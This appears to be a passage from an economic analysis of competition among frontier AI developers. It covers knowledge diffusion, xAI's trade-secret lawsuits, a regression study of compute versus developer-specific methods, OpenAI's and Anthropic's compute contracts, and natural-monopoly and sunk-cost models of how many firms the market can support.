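OpenAI's lead was still valuable. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that customers spent about $3 billion on generative AI in 2023 and that ChatGPT received 39% of it, or roughly $1.2 billion. That is more than ten times the estimated cost of training GPT-4, though that revenue also had to cover staff, failed experiments and running the service. In September 2024, OpenAI's technical lead had almost gone, but it was still well ahead in users and revenue, helped by the brand and user habits its early start had created. But competition reduced what OpenAI could charge,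 and in less than 18 months it cut the price of generating a given amount of text with its leading model by 92%.

### How the know-how spread

Much of what competitors needed was public before OpenAI stopped publishing. In 2017, Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design on which today's language models are based. A year later, Google released BERT, a Transformer language model that others could study and retrain. In 2020 and 2022, researchers published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its developer uses more training compute. A latecomer could choose a proven design and estimate how much a larger training run would improve its model before paying for it. Google's openness also helped a competitor, since OpenAI was the first to build a successful business on the Transformer.

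Papers usually leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from breaking down. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 included Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. xAI recruited its founding team from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire from the leaders, as Meta later did on a large scale. Good researchers also want to work where there are enough chips for their experiments, so companies that already have money can acquire know-how most easily.

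Californian law makes this movement easier. The state's courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which employers in many places can use to stop staff from joining a competitor for a time. Some other states let a company object that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. A Californian court rejected this doctrine in 2002 because it would indirectly impose a non-compete clause. As the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a company in California must show that somebody actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, not just that a former employee is likely to use it.

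Competitors can also learn from how a product behaves. They learned from ChatGPT what was possible and what customers would pay for, and a model's speed and price give some clues to its size. But they can learn little from a model's behaviour about how it was made. In 2023, researchers at Stanford created Alpaca by training a small Meta model on ChatGPT's answers. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that such models could approach the capabilities of much larger ones, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". In response, Vipra and Korinek cited later research that found the imitations did well on common questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, has become more effective since, but in 2023 it could not have produced another GPT-4.

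Patents had stopped Xerox's competitors from building its copier. OpenAI's competitors could not inspect GPT-4, but they were free to build something as good. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the knowledge these competitors used had leaked and how much they had rediscovered themselves. The difference hardly matters for Hymer's theory, since the advantage stops being exclusive in either case.

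### xAI's trade-secret suits

Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how far the law protects knowledge that leaves with an employee. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In September a judge barred him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information was deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer.

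xAI's second suit, against OpenAI itself, failed. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the theft of its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. She refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because it should have investigated before it sued.

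xAI then amended its complaint, and on 15 June 2026 the judge dismissed it again, this time without allowing another attempt. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The court never had to decide whether xAI's accusations were true. The suit against Li and the FBI's investigation were still under way at that point, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

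xAI's early success against Li actually weakened its case against OpenAI. Since he never started work there, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. Even if he had started, proving it would have been hard. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court inferred that a new company had probably used stolen code because it demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after an engineer had left the other firm. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. This inference is much weaker in an industry where most developers announce large improvements every few months.

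Trade-secret law thus gives a developer some protection against an employee who copies files, but very little against a competitor that hires experienced people and lets them apply what they remember. Two suits by one company are limited evidence, but the rulings are consistent with older California decisions, so other developers there should expect similar treatment.

### Changes of leadership since 2023

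OpenAI's rivals began to take the lead at times in 2024. Anthropic briefly held first place on the LMSYS leaderboard in March, although Korinek and Vipra had ranked its best model only sixth by MMLU score a month earlier. Google took first place in August, and OpenAI won it back within a week by releasing an update. In 2025 xAI led for a time after releasing Grok 4 in July, as did Google after releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November.

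By August 2026 Anthropic led. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on an index that combines several tests. xAI, now owned by SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, had caught up with OpenAI.

| Date | Measure | First | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | MMLU score | GPT-4 (90.1) | Gemini Ultra (90.0), Mistral Large (81.2) |
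| September 2024 | LMSYS rating | ChatGPT-4o (1,316) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (1,300), Grok-2 (1,294) |
| August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Opus 5 (63) | Claude Fable 5 (62), Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol (both 61) |

The three measures differ, so the sizes of the gaps cannot be compared across rows. Still, the leader changed either within a measure or from one measure to another, and the lead was usually small.

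xAI's position shows how quickly a developer can fall behind and recover. Its Grok 4.3 ranked only 17th on the index in May 2026, according to the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). Grok 4.6 scored 23 points more than Grok 4.3 and came out in August. It also cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, more than 60% less than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

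xAI did not stay level for long. In September Musk put the next model, Grok 4.7, roughly on a par with Claude Opus 5.0, and said that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November he conceded that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was not as good as Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

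The concession is more believable than the prediction, because Musk stood to gain from promising a better model but not from praising a competitor. His timetable had also slipped. In September he expected Grok 4.8 to finish training within days, but by November it had only just entered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer refines a model by rewarding good results. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of the company's software.

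At the start of December 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No company has kept a clear lead in public models for much longer than OpenAI did with GPT-4, and later leads have mostly lasted months.

### How open the leading group is

We need evidence about newcomers to show that the group is open. The record would look much like this if the same four companies traded the lead and no other firm could join them.

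Anthropic and xAI are the best examples. Anthropic started without a phone, office software or social network business through which to reach customers. It briefly led the leaderboard three years after its founding, and by August 2026 it had the largest known AI revenue. xAI rose faster, with its Grok-2 entering the top three 17 months after Musk founded the company in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how contestable the market was "for someone willing to spend the requisite sum".

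xAI and Anthropic caught up with GPT-4, but both started with advantages that few newcomers have. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the richest people in the world, and xAI could train its models on posts from his social network, X. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and its investors included Google and Amazon. Their success is not evidence that a newcomer without such money and experience could do the same.

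xAI's recovery in 2026 was expensive too. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and some people in the industry credit the purchase for Grok's improvement. The timing fits, but it proves little. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company attributes the better model to a longer training run, better data and an improved training recipe, without saying how much came from Cursor.

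Entry would seem much easier than it was if we looked only at Anthropic and xAI and ignored the companies that dropped out. Inflection AI had the fourth-best model in Korinek and Vipra's comparison of February 2024. A month later, Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in these exits.

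None of the successful newcomers was founded after 2023, which is another reason for caution. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the leading group on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 included Moonshot, which was founded in 2023 and whose Kimi K3 scored 60. Anthropic took three years to catch up, so companies founded after 2023 may just need more time. But they also face higher training costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Gemini Ultra in 2023. If that cost kept tripling every year, a comparable frontier training run in 2026 would cost about $3.5 billion.

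Moonshot is good evidence that the leading group was still open to new firms in 2026, because it came within a few points of the leaders without being one of the American companies that hire each other's staff. The know-how behind GPT-4 did not stay exclusive for long, so if the leading group remains small, the more likely reason is the cost of using such know-how.

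## A study of 809 models: secret methods or more compute

Frontier developers may owe their position to methods that others lack or to computing power that others cannot get, which Hymer lists as separate advantages. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure how much each contributes. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute and concludes that no company is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. The study is the most direct evidence on the question, and it supports the view that compute keeps the leading group small. However, it cannot show why one leader is ahead of another, and its percentages depend on some doubtful figures.

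### How the study separates methods from compute

The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

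They then fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a few extra points are harder to gain near the top, and log-odds account for this. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The coefficient β, estimated at 0.789, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. That would raise a score from 30% to about 49%, or from 85% to about 93%.

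The term δ is shared algorithmic progress, the average improvement of all models since the first period (October 2022 to September 2023). The term ν is developer-specific efficiency, or "secret sauce", which is how much better a company's models score than their compute and release date would predict, relative to models from small developers. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

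A developer effect of ν raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β), where β is 0.789. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(1.407/0.789) = 10^1.78, or about 60. A small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score. The table converts all ten developers' effects in this way.

| Developer | Effect (ν) | Standard error | Compute multiple |
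|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

### Efficient companies and leading companies

Across all 809 models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the differences in performance to compute, 14–18% to the company, and nearly half to the individual model. Within a company, even after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A company with excellent methods evidently can't apply them equally well every time, or doesn't try to, since some models are built for special purposes.

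The ranking of companies is odd if secret methods are the source of leadership. Nvidia and Microsoft come first, though neither had the best model at any point in the period. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the middle, and none of their effects differs significantly from zero. OpenAI's multiple has an approximate 95% range of 0.2 to more than 500. The data include only very large models from these three companies, so it is hard to tell whether a high score is due to the company or to the compute.

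Part of the efficiency at the top of the table probably came from other models. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15% in early 2023 was Google's Flan-UL2. By the end of the period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which took a fiftieth of the compute. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The study's compute figure matches the retraining alone and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how training on synthetic data (text written by other models) can improve efficiency. It also mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, for 3% of the compute.

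Not all of this is secret, since Nvidia and Microsoft published papers on how they made these models. The company effect includes anything a developer does that others do not, whether or not others could copy it, so a large effect does not by itself show that the developer has an exclusive advantage.

Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. The estimates put the whole gain before the middle period, which is hard to believe and may reflect changes in the mix of models. Other estimates are no firmer. Epoch AI lists figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its best guess is tenfold. The figures vary partly because earlier studies assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption could exaggerate the growth rate in one of those studies as much as ninefold.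 Mertens and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each company.

### What the frontier figure means

Mertens and colleagues studied what drove progress at the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 points in log-odds. Compute grew roughly 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9 points. Shared progress added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

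The figure of 80–90% comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues split each model's total performance, rather than the improvement, and found that compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. That share depends on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients give both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, the compute of a tiny model, but give 52% and 81% if it starts at 10²². The breakdown of the improvement does not depend on a starting point, so it is the better evidence.

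Another weakness is that it applies one value of β to models of every size. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, β is only 0.467. At that rate, the same growth in compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, which is still the largest share but no longer the whole improvement.

More importantly for Hymer's theory, the comparison is between a model from 2023 and one from 2025, but a company's advantage is its lead over rivals at the same point in time. Suppose two companies train with equal compute, but one has methods three times as efficient. With β at 0.789, the more efficient company would score about 85% where its rival scored 80%. Methods would explain the entire gap between them, even if compute explained nearly all the progress both had made since 2023.

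The estimated multiples for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (10, 9 and 13) are far too imprecise to show which company had the best methods. The results are more useful for explaining why other companies were missing from the frontier. At the extremes in the table, a company with 61 times the efficiency of a small developer has a large advantage, but not enough to make up for having a thousandth of the compute.

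### Two doubtful compute figures

Developers of closed models rarely disclose how much compute they used, so the study takes estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. These numbers imply that training took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

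The study's figure is therefore probably 7 to 30 times too high, which would put the growth since Llama 2 between 150-fold and 700-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the original β, compute would then account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points, which still supports the conclusion, but less strongly.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and reported that compute remained the main source of progress. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, which scored 73.2%. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study's figure for V3, 10^25.8 operations, appears to count all of them. Counting only the 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one eighteenth as much and only four times the compute of Llama 2.

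With this correction, compute explains about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point gap in log-odds between Llama 2 and V3, and better methods and data must explain most of the rest. This corrects only one model, and correcting every mixture-of-experts model would change the other estimates too. But the check without closed models can't be used to confirm that compute dominates. The correction also means that DeepSeek's position at the bottom of the efficiency table is probably wrong.

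### Reinforcement learning and changing methods

The study's formula covers pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. This omission mattered little when most models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new training techniques could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but was better at programming and search.

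Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the computation these models use while reasoning. When they added the ten models, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard, so the study describes a way of building models that was already changing when its data ended.

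Later figures show how much this stage can contribute. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining. Their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. About half of the recent progress in open-weight models seems to have come from outside pretraining. Some of that progress also took compute, since reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, so not all of it counts as better methods.

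The results were similar on a second test, of competition mathematics, where compute's share was about 75% at the start and 73% at the end. But the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The choice of test affects how important methods look. Neither test measures how well a model carries out long programming tasks, which are closer to what many customers now pay for.

A fixed company effect also treats a developer's methods as equally good throughout the two and a half years. If a company is far ahead for six months and then loses its lead, the study records a modest average, and the temporary advantage is absorbed into the effects of individual models. A company's progress can vary widely from one period to another. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, although Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,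 acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the improvement had been about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years.

One plausible explanation, from the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at about the same time. If so, a company can accumulate valuable know-how long before it appears in a product. When the company first uses that know-how in a much larger training run, a regression on released models can't easily separate the effect of the know-how from that of the added compute.

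### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods are worth more to developers with more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

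Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer saved a larger share of compute as scale grew. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of a notable model in 2023, and arrived at a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Following the 2022 scaling law, which meant using more data for a model of a given size, multiplied that gain by 3.7, and all other improvements together multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, compared with perhaps 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations.

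The Transformer and the scaling law were both public. A developer with a lot of compute gained far more from them than a developer with little, without keeping anything secret. In Hymer's terms, this is an advantage in access to an input, though from outside it would look like superior technology.

Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation is bold, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether extra compute had become more valuable over time, and found no significant change. This is compatible with the result from Gundlach and colleagues, because both changes they identified came before October 2022, when the data on the 809 models begin. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds a more recent candidate, the mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues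 assumed that this design gives a constant twofold gain, but other researchers have estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that keep growing with compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T training compute. With A = 8 and T = 4, capability is 16. Doubling A changes nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use better methods, while doubling T raises capability to 64. The paper also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, with researchers finding methods suited to large training runs because they expected more compute. They might have found different methods had compute been scarce.

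Better data may matter more than better algorithms, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They warn that careful data selection may help large models less, and that much research on recipes made large training runs possible at all.

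If data matter this much at the frontier too, they may be a better basis for a lasting secret than algorithms. An engineer who changes jobs can remember how an algorithm works but cannot memorise a dataset, and taking a copy would risk the kind of lawsuit that xAI brought against Xuechen Li. Patel and Han used only public data, so their experiment cannot show how much private collections are worth.

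Companies also need compute to discover methods. A method that helps only at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a developer that can afford only small experiments may discard it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. The 809-model study counts only the compute that went into the released model. If costly experiments lead to a better method, the benefit appears as company efficiency, although the company could not have found the method without the compute.

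The 41-fold spread within companies suggests that money for experiments does not guarantee good methods. Still, a rival with equal compute can search for its own methods and use what others publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secret methods could slow followers considerably, but that followers should eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared. A company with good methods but little compute has a harder problem, because it may be unable to test its ideas at the scale where they matter.

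## The compute contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Training a leading model and finding better methods both take a great deal of computing power, so whoever secures that power may hold the lasting advantage that secret methods did not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for far more of it than anyone else. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists contracts worth $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic by mid-November, compared with $70.9 billion for Microsoft, the next largest buyer.

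The 89% is a share of contracts and is weak evidence of who has the most chips, because a list of contracts leaves out the large data centres that Google and Meta own. But the contracts combine two of Hymer's advantages. Only a company with very large sales can afford them, which is an economy of scale, and the chips and electricity they cover become unavailable to others, which may amount to privileged access to an input.

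### What the two companies have signed

OpenAI's best-known project is Stargate. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They later described the goal as 10 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the industry measures data centres in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run.

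The announcement bound nobody to spend $500 billion. The contract that followed is for about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, which must first build the capacity. In November 2026 Oracle said it had secured all the funding to build it, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had also promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft when it restructured in October 2025. AIStockWire puts the two developers' combined commitments to Amazon at $248 billion. Anthropic's share is $110 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

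OpenAI kept adding capacity in 2026. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The campus matches the total capacity planned for Stargate. In November OpenAI signed a six-year deal with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD chips, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

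Anthropic relies more on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, chips that the two companies design themselves. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom to 6 April 2026 and its agreement with Amazon to 20 April. According to the investor site inter.capital, the Google and Broadcom agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031, and the Amazon agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts for more than $100 billion over ten years.

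More is publicly known about Anthropic's contract terms than about OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before its initial public offering in November 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

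| Buyer and supplier | Date | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | 2025 | about $300 billion | right to cancel undisclosed |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | right to cancel undisclosed |
| OpenAI, SB Energy | August 2026 | 10 gigawatts | lease |
| Anthropic, Google | by November 2026 | at least $121.3 billion | owed regardless of use |
| Anthropic, Amazon | by November 2026 | at least $110.0 billion | owed regardless of use |
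| Anthropic, Microsoft | by November 2026 | at least $44.9 billion | owed regardless of use |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | May to October 2026 | up to $120.5 billion | runs through 2029 |
| Anthropic, AMD | July 2026 | up to 2 gigawatts | upper limit, not a minimum |

A contract for "at least" an amount differs greatly from one for "up to" that amount. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, about two thirds of the total. Anthropic can still end the three cloud deals among these if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts, which may be just as firm as Anthropic's.

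Newspaper totals for Anthropic's compute contracts range from $475 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Up to $150 billion of the $750 billion was still under negotiation, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The highest total, $900.9 billion, comes from an amended filing of 10 November. About half of it, $451.2 billion, is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, and some of those leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

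Anthropic signed nearly all of this within a year. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company rushing to secure capacity after unexpected demand for its programming and office assistants. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) relays that the $517 billion covers 14.8 gigawatts, or about $35 billion per gigawatt.

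### Natural monopoly

Suppose a developer spends a fixed amount F on research and training, and c on serving each unit it sells. If it sells q units, its average cost is F/q + c. With F at $25 billion and c at $1, the average cost is $1.50 for 50 billion units and $2 for 25 billion. One developer could supply the 50 billion units for $75 billion, while two that shared the market would spend a total of $100 billion.

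The natural monopoly that Vipra and Korinek saw in AI rests on this saving. Economists define natural monopoly by subadditivity. A cost function C is subadditive at output q if C(q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … for every way of dividing q among two or more firms. If C(q) = F + cq, dividing the output among k firms adds (k − 1)F to the total cost, so the condition always holds. Because the test compares total costs, a market can be a natural monopoly even when one firm's average cost has begun to rise, as long as adding a second firm would cost more.

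The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI fits this description, because the most capable models have very high fixed costs and large economies of scale. They therefore propose regulating it with tools from railway and utility law, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

The account of the costs is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the term "natural monopoly" suggests. Subadditivity means that one firm could supply the market at the lowest total cost, but a market can still support several firms at a higher total cost. The comparison also assumes that every firm makes the same product. If one developer's model is better at programming and another's at translation, a single supplier would save money, but buyers would lose variety they value.

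How many firms can survive depends on revenue. Let R be the market's yearly revenue and m the share of it that remains after serving customers. If n equal firms divide the market, each has mR/n left to pay for F. They break even when mR/n = F, so the largest number of firms is

n = mR/F

A hypothetical market with R = $200 billion, m = 0.5 and F = $25 billion has room for four firms. A fifth firm would have to spend $25 billion to earn $20 billion.

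The formula holds m fixed, although more competitors usually push prices down. In a standard model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot, firms with identical products choose how much to produce, and buyers spend a fixed total. The margin is 1/n, each firm has R/n² left for its fixed cost, and the limit is n = √(R/F). Under this model, the invented market would have room for only two firms. If its revenue grew fourfold while F stayed the same, the limit would double instead of quadrupling.

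### Sutton's model of rising fixed costs

On either formula, growth should eventually make room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why it often doesn't. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient salt works, are exogenous because technology sets them. Others are endogenous because firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to win customers from each other.

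With endogenous costs, a larger market makes it worth spending more on quality. If every firm spends a fixed share a of market revenue, then F = aR, and revenue cancels out of the number of firms, n = mR/(aR) = m/a. In the invented market, a is 0.125, and the market has room for four firms whether it is worth $200 billion or $2 trillion.

Sutton also derived the spending from the firms' own choices. In his basic example, raising quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by γ%, and competition works as in Cournot's model. In equilibrium no firm can gain by spending slightly more or less, which requires γF = 2R(n − 1)²/n³, and no further firm can enter profitably, which requires F = R/n². Combining the two gives

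n + 1/n − 2 = γ/2

For γ = 4.5, the result is again four firms, regardless of market size. A higher γ makes quality more expensive to improve, so each firm stops raising its spending sooner and the market can support more firms. Nobody has measured γ for AI models.

The food and drink industries Sutton studied in six countries broadly fit the theory. Industries making plain goods such as salt and sugar could be less concentrated in larger countries, while those that relied on heavy advertising stayed concentrated even where the market was large. His later work added that specialists can survive alongside a large firm if research on one product does not help with others. Research on a general-purpose AI model can be used in many products at once, which favours the large firm.

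Hymer expected giant firms to end their conflict, but in Sutton's model competition can keep the number of firms small without collusion. Firms raise their spending to compete, and the market has few firms because another entrant would lose money.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus provides rough numbers for these formulas. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the same period and a computing bill of $2.4 billion for serving customers. That leaves roughly $6.5 billion for research and training in six months, compared with the $9 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in all of 2025. The $6.5 billion covers experiments and failed attempts as well as finished models,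 so it is not the cost of one training run.

Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after paying the costs of serving customers. Azhar estimated that customers spent $110 billion outside China. If every leading developer had Anthropic's margin and spent $13 billion a year on research computing, that revenue would support about seven developers (0.85 × 110 / 13). The true number could be higher because revenue has grown since the period Azhar covered, or lower because the $13 billion leaves out salaries and part of the $110 billion stays with companies that resell access to models.

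An 85% margin with several capable competitors is also far above Cournot's prediction, under which even two firms would keep only half. This is probably because buyers do not regard the models as interchangeable, as the price gap between closed and open-weight models suggested.

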